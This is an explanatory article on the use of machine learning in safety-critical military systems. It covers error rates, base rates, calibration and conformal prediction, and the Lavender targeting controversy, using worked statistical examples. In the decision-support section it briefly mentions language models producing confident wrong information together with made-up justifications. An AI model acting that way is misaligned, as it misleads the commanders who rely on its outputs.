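# Guidelines for using machine learning in safety-critical military systems

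## Which military systems are at issue, and what do the guidelines say?

In machine learning, engineers make software by fitting a mathematical model to examples instead of writing out every instruction. Armed forces use it to find vehicles in drone footage, forecast which engine parts will wear out, rank possible targets and draft documents. Some of these uses are safety-critical, meaning that a failure in operation can kill or injure people or cause grave damage. The guidelines for safety-critical uses are advice from engineers, research institutes and a few military bodies, not one official code, and they overlap and sometimes disagree. They all start from the difficulty that engineers can measure how often a trained model is right over thousands of cases but cannot predict which individual outputs will be wrong.

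Military systems that contain machine learning are widely used in 2026. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and submarines among the deployed weapons with machine learning. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the think tank cep, describes frontline operators who use the Maven Smart System to help them find and strike targets. Responsible Statecraft reported that American forces also used AI targeting tools in the 2026 campaign against Iran. However, Mary Cummings writes in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) that the vast majority of AI inside the weapons themselves is rule-based, an older technique than machine learning.

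### One radar track, labelled two ways

"Artificial intelligence" covers both techniques. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* applies the term to machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, and treats machine learning as a subset. The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows how machine learning differs from other AI.

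A ship's radar joins successive echoes from an object into a track, a record of where the object is and how it moves. The crew wants each track labeled hostile or not hostile.

In a rule-based system, an engineer writes an explicit test, such as: "If the track moves faster than 300 metres per second, label it hostile." This rule labels a supersonic missile hostile, but not an airliner, which cruises at about 250 metres per second. Anyone can read the rule and work out how it will label any track, including the ones it gets wrong. For example, it will always label a cruise missile flying at 240 metres per second "not hostile".

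Larger systems of this kind, which combine many facts and rules by logic, are called symbolic AI. From "this track exceeds 300 metres per second" and "no airliner exceeds 300 metres per second", such a system can derive "this track is not an airliner". Symbolic AI was at its strongest in the 1980s and 1990s, and the US used it to plan logistics for Operation Desert Storm in 1991. Its weakness is that it reasons with exact logical statements, while the computer's information about the world comes from noisy sensors.

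The other method begins with examples. The engineer collects 10,000 past tracks whose true identity somebody later established, and chooses a formula with some adjustable numbers in it. A simple choice would be:

z = a + b × speed + c × rate of descent

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the model's estimate of the probability that the track is hostile, and a, b and c are the adjustable numbers, or parameters. They start at arbitrary values. The training program runs each example through the formula and computes a penalty called the loss, which is −ln(p) if the track was hostile and −ln(1−p) if it was not. For a hostile track, an estimate of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and an estimate of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program adds up the losses, moves a, b and c slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats until the total stops falling.

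Suppose the program sets a = −9, b = 0.03 and c = 0.05. An airliner in level flight at 250 metres per second then gets z = −1.5 and p = 0.18. The slow cruise missile that the speed rule missed, now losing 60 metres of height each second, gets z = 1.2 and p = 0.77. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier labels both correctly, which the rule could not do. But an airliner in an emergency descent, still at 250 metres per second and losing 40 metres of height each second, gets z = 0.5 and p = 0.62, so the classifier labels it "hostile". Nobody programmed it to do so. The examples included many diving missiles and hardly any airliners in emergencies, and the fitting procedure chose the parameters that minimised the total penalty.

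An engineer could still find this flaw by hand in a model with three parameters. A modern neural network, a model made of many layers of simple computing units, has millions or billions of parameters. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, notes that engineers cannot find the gaps left by the training examples by inspecting the inside of such a network.

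They test it instead. Before training, the engineer sets aside 2,000 of the 10,000 tracks as a held-out test set. These tracks are kept out of training because a flexible enough model can reproduce its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 are hostile, and the classifier catches 90 of them but also labels 38 of the 1,900 harmless tracks hostile. The 38 false alarms are called false positives, and the 10 missed hostile tracks are called false negatives. Together they make 48 errors, or 2.4% of the test set. The engineer can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. For example, requiring p above 0.9 would reduce false positives but let more missiles through.

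Designers can't always tell beforehand which kind of error will matter more. Cummings sorted the 2023 crashes of self-driving cars in California and attributed 50% to possible false detections, in which the car braked hard for a nonexistent obstacle and was hit from behind. She attributed 10% to missed detections. The true share of false detections is probably lower than 50%, because she inferred them from rear-end collisions, which also make up about 30% of crashes among human drivers. Still, the designers had anticipated missed detections but not false ones.

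### Good on average, uncertain in each case

A 2.4% error rate describes the whole set of tracks rather than the one now on the screen. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) base their advice to armed forces on this distinction in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*. They argue that a model accepted for some application probably works very well on average and for typical inputs, but that any given result may be wrong and the model cannot identify which results are wrong.

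They explain why with an example in which the true relation is y = x². The model never receives that equation, only eleven points measured from it with small errors, and the training procedure fits a smooth curve through them. The curve nearly matches the true relation where the points are accurate and close together, but is slightly off where a measurement was slightly off. Between two points that lie far apart, there are no data to constrain the curve, and it drifts away from the true relation. A more flexible model, such as a deep neural network, could swing wildly there. The curve still gives a value for every x, and the value alone doesn't show whether it comes from a region with many points or from the gap.

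The errors are also unfamiliar. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a language model (a program that generates text by predicting likely next words) that was asked how a surgeon was related to a boy. The question stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, but the model answered that the surgeon was his mother. A similar riddle with the answer "the mother" is common on the internet, and the model repeated that answer despite what the question said. In their military example, a targeting aid is similarly highly confident that a site is hostile because it resembles hostile sites from earlier conflicts, although the site has since become a civilian supply point.

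Their account is too pessimistic about estimating uncertainty. They write that an AI system will report any result with too much confidence, and that the known techniques for estimating uncertainty are expensive, hard to implement and often missing from commercial products. The National Academies treat uncertainty estimation as an engineering requirement. Each learned component, meaning each part whose behaviour comes from fitting, should output a confidence level, and the builders should adjust these levels until outputs given 99% confidence are correct 99% of the time. This does not identify which outputs are wrong, but it lets a designer send doubtful cases somewhere safer.

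The radar classifier's parameters are fixed once training ends, so the same input always gives the same output. The airliner in the emergency descent will get 0.62 every time, and running the program again will not reduce the uncertainty about whether that answer is correct. Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, calls symbolic systems deterministic in this sense and says that neural networks give different outputs each time they run. That is true of most language models as people use them, because the software draws each next word partly at random, but it is not true of the classifier.

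### What an error costs

The National Academies count a system as safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can harm its users, the public or the environment, or have other catastrophic consequences. Most of their examples are civilian, such as cars, reactors and ventilators, but the list also includes missile guidance, aircraft avionics and command and control. They define safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. No system has zero risk, so a system counts as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates for that use. For the same aircraft, that level differs between an airline and an air force.

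Engineering standards define four safety integrity levels. A traffic light may need only the lowest, while fly-by-wire flight control, in which a computer sits between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, needs the highest. Under existing software standards, critical subsystems can aim for failure rates below one in a billion. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, a 5% error rate counts as excellent. The first figure measures subsystem failures and the second measures wrong labels per image, so they are not directly comparable, but the National Academies judge the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

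Military uses fall along the same scale, roughly in this order.

| Use | A typical error | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance forecasts and paperwork | The model flags a sound part as worn | Labour and spare parts |
| Image analysis | A truck gets the label "tank" | An analyst's time, or a false entry in an intelligence report |
| Decision support for commanders | A forecast of enemy behaviour rests on thin data | A bad plan, which staff may have hours to question |
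| Target recognition | A civilian vehicle gets the label "hostile", or a missile does not | Deaths, often with seconds to notice |
| Flight control | The controller issues an unstable command | The aircraft, and anyone aboard or beneath it |

Language models used as assistants don't have their own row in the table because they can be part of the systems in any row. If a model invents a sentence in a draft memo, someone has to correct it, but the same error in a summary that a targeting cell relies on could be much more serious.

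The ranking depends on how a system is used, not on the technique. Cummings points out that a drone that mistakes a truck for a tank may do no damage on a reconnaissance flight, but the same mistake is grave if the drone is there to deliver a weapon. A system's rank can also change. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists predictive maintenance and operational planning as areas where AI can add efficiency, even in the nuclear enterprise. A wrong maintenance forecast does little harm while mechanics still inspect the aircraft on the old schedule. If the air force drops the inspections because it trusts the forecast, a fault the forecast misses can cause a part to fail in flight.

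The time operators have to intervene matters as well as the severity of a mistake. HCSS (2025), a strategic studies centre in The Hague, compares systems used at sea with those used in space. At sea, a misclassified mine or an undetected hostile vessel can lead to deaths or escalate a conflict, and operators have little time to intervene. A satellite operator deciding whether to dodge debris usually has hours or days to review the system's advice, although a mistake can destroy the satellite and create more debris.

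Decision support is the hardest use to classify. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can compute where a shell will land, but no amount of data can remove the uncertainty about what an enemy will do next, and combat data is scarce. Using a language model for decision support can make this worse, because it may produce wrong information that sounds confident, along with a made-up justification.

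On flight control, the National Academies report that training by trial and error can produce very effective controllers for complicated machines, but that these controllers may behave unstably and crash.

Cummings judges risk by the consequences of an error and the unpredictability of the software, and she ranks generative AI (models that produce text or images) in weapons as the riskiest combination. She would bar it from any role in weapon control until researchers can predict when it will fabricate, but would accept it for back-office work. Much of her evidence on reasoning consists of GPT-4's scores, which newer models have far exceeded. Her demand for prediction does not depend on those scores, because a model that fabricates less often is still hard to use in a weapon if nobody can predict when it will fabricate.

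### The guidelines and their authors

Four pieces of advice recur.

- Read a performance figure as a statement about many cases, because it does not tell an operator whether the output in front of him is one of the errors.
- Combine learned components with rule-based ones in a hybrid system, because people can read a rule and check beforehand what it will do.
- Begin where errors are cheap and extend use step by step, because some failures appear only in real operation.
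- Check what vendors claim, because a demonstration under chosen conditions is not a test.

No single source argues equally strongly for all four. The first is the main argument of Stadelmann and colleagues, who write for military readers without technical training. Their recommendations are more about people than software. They advise teaching everyone involved the basics of machine learning, keeping human judgement active, and recording how staff used each output. They do not recommend rule-based hybrids or vendor checks.

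The National Academies provide most of the engineering guidance. Because learned components have significant error rates, a system should act cautiously when it is uncertain, such as a vehicle slowing down for an object it cannot identify. A separate team should do the verification, using its own data.

The argument for step-by-step use comes mainly from Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, who points to the long testing that military drones went through before deployment. On a smaller scale, CSET similarly advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their units may use a decision aid.

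*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) warns that companies present nearly functional systems as ready. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, concludes that states' legal obligations and policy commitments require procurement authorities to remain able to test suppliers' claims independently. JAPCC's *AI Handbook* teaches NATO commanders how models learn so that they can judge products on realistic expectations rather than marketing.

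The hybrid guideline is the most disputed. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) argues that complex learned models cannot guarantee performance and asks the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Stadelmann and colleagues say the field is still at an early stage, and the National Academies find that its models do well mainly in simulation. Cummings, whose later work Carchidi draws on, went further in 2021, arguing that combining the two techniques will not eliminate their brittleness because neither can cope with great uncertainty. Her objection applies most strongly to hybrids meant to reason through confused situations, and much less to a simple rule that forbids the ship to fire at any track inside a civil air corridor, whatever value of p the classifier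 gives.

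## What does an accuracy figure say about a single decision?

The radar classifier described above mislabelled 2.4% of its test tracks. But a sailor who sees "hostile" on the screen needs to know what share of "hostile" labels are correct, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. On the test set it was about 70%, because 90 of the 128 tracks labelled hostile were hostile. One track in twenty in that test set was hostile, but at sea the proportion may be far lower. If one track in a thousand is hostile, the same classifier will label about 2,088 of every 100,000 tracks hostile, and about 90 of those labels, or 4%, will be correct.

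### Rare targets and false alarms

The proportion of cases that really are what a system looks for is the base rate. Suppose a program examines 10,000 objects in satellite images, and 50 of them are missile launchers. The program raises an alarm for 95% of the launchers and, wrongly, for 5% of the other objects. Write L for "the object is a launcher" and A for "the program raises an alarm". The chance that an alarm is correct is the chance of a launcher and an alarm together, divided by the chance of any alarm at all:

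P(L | A) = P(L and A) / P(A)

Alarms come both from launchers and from other objects, so both belong in the denominator. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, this becomes Bayes' rule in the form that matters here:

positive predictive value = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

With b = 0.005, d = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the probability that an alarm is correct is 0.087. The program finds about 48 of the 50 launchers but also raises about 498 false alarms, because 5% of 9,950 is much more than 95% of 50. The table shows what happens if the developer reduces only the false-alarm rate.

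| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48 | 498 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 48 | 50 | 49% |
| 0.05% | 48 | 5 | 91% |

So the developer has to cut false alarms about a hundredfold for nine in ten alarms to be correct. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often alarms are correct or how many launchers the program finds. The program in the first row classifies 95% of objects correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.5% correctly while finding no launchers.

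Even the first program is useful for narrowing a search, though it would be bad for choosing what to bomb. The roughly 9,455 objects without an alarm include only two or three launchers, so analysts can concentrate on the other 545.

Writing Bayes' rule with odds makes it easier to see what a second alarm adds. The odds that an alarm is correct equal the odds before the alarm multiplied by d/f, the likelihood ratio. The odds of a launcher start at 1 to 199, and an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 19 raises them to 19 to 199. If a second sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the odds rise to 361 to 199, a probability of about 64%. This calculation is valid only if the two sensors make unrelated errors. An inflatable decoy that triggers a false alarm from one camera will probably trigger one from another, in which case the second alarm adds almost no evidence.

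### Thirty images of one item

Errors also build up when one decision depends on many outputs. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of a program for visual inspection that is right about 95% of images. Some items are too large for one image, so the program examines up to 30 images of each. The chance that it gets all 30 right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times, which is 0.215, and so the chance of at least one error is

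1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.785

They conclude that one should expect a wrong overall result from every use of the system. This is an overstatement, because by their own figure about one item in five comes through without an error. But their general point is right, since to get 95% of items completely right, the program would have to be right about 99.83% of images.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake on one image makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely. Real errors tend to cluster. Suppose a tenth of the items pass the camera in bad light, where the program gets 32% of images wrong, and the rest pass in good light, where it gets 2% wrong. The average error rate is still 5%, but now only about 51% of items have at least one error. At the extremes, the figure would drop to 5% if a dirty lens spoiled either all the images of an item or none, and rise to 100%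 if the errors were spread so evenly that every item got one or two. A per-image accuracy of 95% is compatible with all three figures.

It also assumes that a single error makes the result for the whole item wrong. That is reasonable for a factory checking parts for cracks, where a false alarm on any image means a sound part is rejected. It is less reasonable for a drone that films the same truck in 30 frames, because the software can take a majority vote. If errors were independent, a 5% error rate per frame would produce a wrong majority around once in ten trillion votes. But 30 frames of one truck are nearly the same picture, so the errors are not independent. If a tarpaulin makes the truck look like a rocket launcher in the first frame, the software will probably make the same mistake in the other 29, and the vote will not correct it.

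The expected number of errors is the same whether or not the errors are independent. A system that makes 1,000 identifications a day and gets 1% wrong will average ten errors a day, whether they are spread evenly or all happen on one foggy morning.

### What a stated confidence promises

Many systems attach a probability to each output. In War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, Eichler and Thompson imagine a soldier whose pocket drone reports three men a kilometre away with a 59% chance of being hostile. They interpret this to mean that the group would be hostile in 59 of 100 cases like this one, although the figure seems to describe the case at hand. On his tablet, the soldier can choose to investigate further, hand the track to a larger aircraft or coordinate a strike. Eichler and Thompson expect some soldiers to read 59% as a coin toss and others as a near certainty.

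A soldier who reads the number correctly still has to decide what to do. Suppose his commander considers killing a harmless group nine times as bad as letting a hostile one pass. If p is the probability that the group is hostile, a strike does less expected harm than letting the group pass only when p is greater than 9 × (1 − p), which means p above 0.9. At 59%, sending the drone for a closer look is the obvious choice.

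The frequency reading is only correct if the system is calibrated. A calibrated classifier meets the condition

P(hostile | the classifier outputs q) = q

for every value of q. Engineers check this by collecting, say, all the test tracks that got a score near 0.9 and counting whether about 90% of them were hostile. Brigadier General Richard Coffman, who led work on the US Army's future armoured vehicles, asked for something similar when he told a conference that machine information should come with a "confidence factor", as Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* reported.

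Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. If 5% of tracks are hostile, a program that scores every track 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell hostile tracks from others. A more sophisticated classifier can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about a particular kind of track. Suppose 1,000 tracks score 0.9 and 900 of them are hostile, so the score is calibrated. Suppose also that 950 of the tracks are over open sea, and 890 of those are hostile, while the other 50 are in a civil air corridor, and only 10 of those are hostile. A sailor who knows only the score should put the chance that a track is hostile at 90%, but one who also knows that the track is in the corridor should put it at 20%. One track belongs to many groups, each with its own frequency, which philosophers call the reference class problem.

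Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and other researchers began developing in the late 1990s, gives a stronger guarantee than calibration. It outputs a set of labels instead of a single label. An engineer could add it to the radar classifier as follows.

1. She takes 999 tracks of known identity that the classifier did not train on.
2. For each track, she computes a misfit score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.
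3. She sorts the 999 scores from smallest to largest and notes the 950th. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For each new track, the program keeps every label with a misfit of 0.7 or less, which means every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.3.

The slow cruise missile from the earlier example had p = 0.77, so the program keeps only "hostile". The airliner in level flight had p = 0.18, so it keeps only "not hostile". The airliner in the emergency descent had p = 0.62, which the classifier alone had labelled hostile. The program keeps both labels in the set for that airliner, so the crew knows that it must identify the aircraft some other way.

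The method guarantees that

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is the new track, Y is its true label, C(X) is the set of labels and α is the error rate the engineer has chosen to tolerate, here 5%. The proof is short. If the new track comes from the same source as the 999 others, its misfit score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted order. In 950 of those places, the true label stays in the set. This holds however bad the classifier is, although a bad classifier will produce many sets that contain both labels. It stops holding if conditions change, because the new track then no longer comes from the same source.

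The guarantee is still an average over tracks. If 5% of tracks are hostile, a program that labelled every track "not hostile" would meet the 95% guarantee while missing every hostile one. Engineers can fix this by running the procedure separately on hostile and harmless tracks, which gives a 95% guarantee for each. They can do the same for tracks inside the air corridor, or any other group they define in advance and have enough examples of.

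Without further assumptions, no method can usefully guarantee, for each individual track, a 95% chance that its answer includes the true identity. Speed and rate of descent vary continuously, so a new track almost never matches an old one exactly. The old data are therefore consistent with tracks at exactly these readings being always hostile or never hostile. To meet the guarantee in both cases, a method would have to include "hostile" and "not hostile" each at least 95% of the time, so it would answer "could be either" for at least nine such tracks in ten. Better models and more data don't remove this limit. An engineer can avoid it by assuming, for example, that similar tracks have similar identities, but the guarantee then depends on how well that assumption holds.

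### Forecasting a force and judging an officer

Some decisions are about groups, and for these the user needs a statement about many cases. The Institute for Defense Analyses (2021), a research centre that works for the US government, built a Retention Prediction Model that estimates how likely each service member is to stay until a given date. The Pentagon's planners want these estimates so they can see which career fields will run short of people.

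Suppose a field has 10,000 members and the model correctly gives each an 80% chance of staying for another year. The planner should expect 8,000 to stay. If the members decide independently, the total will fall between about 7,920 and 8,080 in 95% of years. The model can't identify which members will leave, but the planner needs only the total, in which the individual errors largely cancel out.

Errors that affect everyone in the same way don't cancel out. If civilian pay rises and everyone's chance of staying falls to 75%, the field loses another 500 people, and a larger sample doesn't reduce that error. The Institute for Defense Analyses warns about such changes in the environment and about chance patterns in old data. For example, a model may link hot weather to worse trainee performance when the real cause is that summer courses have fewer instructors per student. The Institute describes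 the retention predictions as high-quality in its summary but gives no accuracy figures there.

A promotion board's task is different because it judges one named officer. If 70% of officers with records like hers did well at the next rank, the board still doesn't know whether she will, and an opposite mistake about another officer doesn't correct a mistake about her. Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues (2023), in *Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management*, also note that old records reflect the rules of their time. Women were once barred from American combat posts, so a model trained on records from that time may learn that women do not advance in them. A board that relied on such a model would penalize a woman who had served in a combat post because of a rule that no longer exists.

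Since 2013, US policy has allowed promotion boards to consider automated summaries of an officer's record. Gelder and colleagues don't conclude that boards should avoid machine learning, but they distinguish a program that condenses information for the board from one that makes the decision. They add that a board that accepts the output uncritically has in effect let the program decide.

The consequences of an error also matter. Offering a retention bonus, like granting a promotion, is a decision about one person, but if the model is wrong, the service has only paid someone who would have stayed anyway. The same error rate could be acceptable for bonuses but not for promotions.

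### Lavender and its 10%

The best-known dispute over an error rate in war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that holds information on suspected militants in Gaza. Abraham's (2024) investigation *‘Lavender’*, for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that officers knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male.

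Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred how the system probably works, mostly from a book and a 2023 presentation by officers of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The presentation described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes to be Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning. It is trained on a list of people whom the military considers militants and on data about a much larger population whose status is unconfirmed. It finds features that the people on the list share and scores everyone else by how closely they match. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak say that each person in Gaza gets a score from 1 to 100, and that everyone above a chosen threshold becomes a target. The Jerusalem Post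 reports that three people familiar with the system separately told the Washington Post that Lavender scored each person's likelihood of membership.

This kind of training makes errors hard to measure. The data include no confirmed civilians, so developers can't count how many civilians the model flags. They can estimate the error rate if they assume that the known militants are a random sample of all militants. That assumption was probably false for Lavender, because a senior officer told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and junior operatives were most of the people Lavender marked.

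According to Abraham's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the army's intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged, about two weeks into the war. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then reportedly approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists.

The 90% is therefore a positive predictive value. It already reflects the low base rate of militants, so it would be wrong to put the 10% into Bayes' rule as a false-alarm rate. If 3,700 of 37,000 marked people were civilians, in a population of 2.3 million, the system wrongly marked only about 0.16% of civilians. A spokesman could truthfully report that it cleared more than 99.8% of civilians, even though one in ten of the people it marked was a civilian.

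A figure based on several hundred cases has a sampling error of a few percentage points, but the other problems are larger. The checkers' own judgement determined which cases counted as correct, and "affiliated with Hamas" is a wider category than "member of its military wing". A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of Hamas operatives included civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, the share of lawful targets was below 90%.

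The threshold also changed. The same senior officer said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Suppose 20,000 people score above the original threshold and 90% of them are militants. Lowering the threshold adds 10,000 people, of whom 60% are militants. Militants still make up 80% of the whole list, but someone added by the change has only a 60% chance of being a militant. A check made at the original threshold can't detect this lower figure.

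Finally, the army found people through their phones. The officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. If the sample check tested only whether the name on file belonged to a militant, these mistakes would be in addition to the 10%. Checking that the voice on the phone was male would not catch them.

The Israeli military rejects most of this. The IDF (2024), in a statement updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. It says that inclusion in the database cannot by itself justify identifying a person as a target. By its account, a human analyst has to make the identification, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it, and a commander has to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually. The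 IDF adds that such tools make analysts less prone to error, but it publishes no error rate. In an earlier reply to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

That last denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which an officer of Unit 8200 described such a system. The claims about procedure are harder to judge, because officers under pressure can skip an independent examination that a directive requires. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully check the reports unless the IDF opens its systems. Human Rights Watch also could not document when and where the military used the tools.

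Much of the disagreement is about what happened after Lavender marked a name. If analysts investigated every name from scratch, a list that was 90% right would have been a very good source of leads, and the wrong 10% would mostly have wasted their time. If they spent 20 seconds on each name, most of the wrong ones would have stayed on the target list.

### People generalise too

A good objection to treating machine judgements as specially statistical is that human judgements are statistical too. A soldier who decides that a man is carrying a rifle relies on resemblance to rifles he has seen before, and some of the men he is sure about are carrying sticks or tools. If a commander may not act on a model's output because the model's accuracy was measured over many cases, he may not act on the soldier's report either. The senior officer in Abraham's article went further, saying he had "much more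 trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

The objection is right that a figure about a group is evidence about its members. If someone knows only that a person is on a list and that 90% of the people on it are militants, the reasonable estimate of the chance that this person is a militant is 90%. But people usually know more than this, or could find out more, as the air corridor example showed.

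Philosophers of law have argued about the remaining difference for decades. In L. Jonathan Cohen's standard example, from 1977, a thousand people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid. A spectator picked at random probably got in without paying, yet few people think a court should make him pay on that basis alone. The evidence would be the same if he had bought a ticket. Testimony that he climbed the fence could also be wrong, but it would probably not exist if he had come through the gate.

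The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which here is how much more often it occurs among militants than among civilians. The book by the head of Unit 8200 lists frequent changes of phone among the features that could raise a person's score. But Just Security notes that civilians in Gaza often change numbers because the fighting has cost them their phones or their service. If civilians do this nearly as often as militants, the ratio is close to 1 and the feature is almost useless as evidence. A sighting of a man loading a rocket has a very high ratio. This "case-specific" evidence is the same kind of evidence as the phone changes, and a model can use it too if someone supplies it. The fault is in acting on weak evidence about someone when stronger evidence is available.

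The claim that people err too needs figures, and there are few good ones. Coffman remarked at a conference in 2019 that people scanning through a gunsight detect between 80% and 85% of what is there. That detection rate can't be compared with Lavender's 90%, which is the share of marked people who were correctly marked. In the same article, Breaking Defense reports that a former director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, admitted its early versions were right little more than half the time. Current systems are much better, but a fair comparison would still require people and software to judge the same cases with the same time and information, and a count of both missed targets and false alarms. Abraham's sources gave no error rate for the slower human process that Lavender replaced.

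The same error rate could lead to very different amounts of harm, depending on the number of targets. In earlier wars, according to Abraham's sources, analysts built a case against each of a few dozen senior operatives. At a 10% error rate, a list of 50 targets would include five mistakes, and a list of 37,000 would include 3,700. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* reports the hope that AI will reduce human error and limit civilian harm, and contrasts it with the evidence from Gaza. A lower error rate per target would not fulfil that hope if the number of targets rose faster than the rate fell.

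A model's mistakes are also more alike than those of a group of people. One tired analyst may misjudge a policeman whom another would have cleared, but a model that has learned to treat police communications as suspicious will misjudge policemen all over the territory. But Stadelmann and colleagues observe that people and AI systems make different errors, which is a reason to use both. If a gunner and a program each miss 15% of targets, and the misses are unrelated, only about 2% escape both, though someone then has to sort out the false alarms from both.

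The law of war adds a requirement that no error rate can satisfy by itself. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots cites the rule that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. These rules set no percentage at which doubt ends, and they apply to the particular attack that a commander is about to make. The IDF's own procedures also call for an assessment of each strike. But one of Abraham's sources said that officers who were unsure about a particular target went ahead anyway because "statistically it's fine".

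Just Security argues that even a system that is right 99.9% of the time isn't good enough if the military cannot explain how it applies the law in the remaining cases. This is more reasonable as a demand about procedure than as a demand for perfection, which would rule out human soldiers too, because which checks are feasible depends on the time and information available. A crew with eight seconds before a missile hits may have nothing better than the classifier's label. An analyst waiting for a man to come home in the evening has hours, and could take a few minutes to find out who is carrying his phone.

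## How much testing shows that failures are rare?

The calculations so far treated error rates as known. In practice, an engineer estimates them from a limited number of trials, and rarer failures take more trials to measure. If she runs 299 independent trials and sees no failure, she can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than 1% of cases. She needs about three billion trials without a failure to claim, with the same confidence, that it fails in fewer than one case in a billion.

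### Runs without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the outcome of one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineer wants a run so long that a system with failure rate p would complete it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

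| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failure |
|---|---|
| Fails in fewer than 5% of cases | 59 |
| Fails in fewer than 1% of cases | 299 |
| Fails in fewer than 0.1% of cases | 2,995 |
| Fails in fewer than one case in a million | About 3 million |

The 95% describes the test procedure, not the chance that a system that passes is good, which also depends on the share of tested systems that are bad. Suppose that 90 of 100 candidate systems fail 1% of the time and the other ten never fail. After 299 trials each, all ten perfect systems pass, along with four or five of the others on average, so about 31% of the systems that pass are bad.

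Another common method starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a version that initially treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The estimate after testing is (failures + 1) / (trials + 2). After 299 trials without a failure, this gives 0.33%, which is more cautious than the 0% obtained by dividing failures by trials.

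When some trials fail, the engineer can report a confidence interval for the failure rate. The radar classifier missed 10 of the 100 hostile tracks in its test set, so the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.9% to 17.6%. If the true rate were 4.9%, the chance of ten or more misses would be 2.5%, and if it were 17.6%, the chance of ten or fewer would also be 2.5%. The classifier also raised 38 false alarms on 1,900 harmless tracks, which gives an estimated false alarm rate of 2% and an interval from about 1.4% to 2.7%. This estimate is much more precise than the one for misses because few of the tracks were hostile.

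Failures also increase the number of trials a claim requires. To show a rate below 1%, the engineer needs 299 trials with no failure, 473 with one, 628 with two or 1,049 with five. She has to choose one of these plans in advance. If she plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 if one fails, the probability that a system with a 1% failure rate passes rises from 5% to 7.6%.

### One failure in a billion hours

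The best-known reliability requirement comes from civil aviation, where catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the 3/p rule, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

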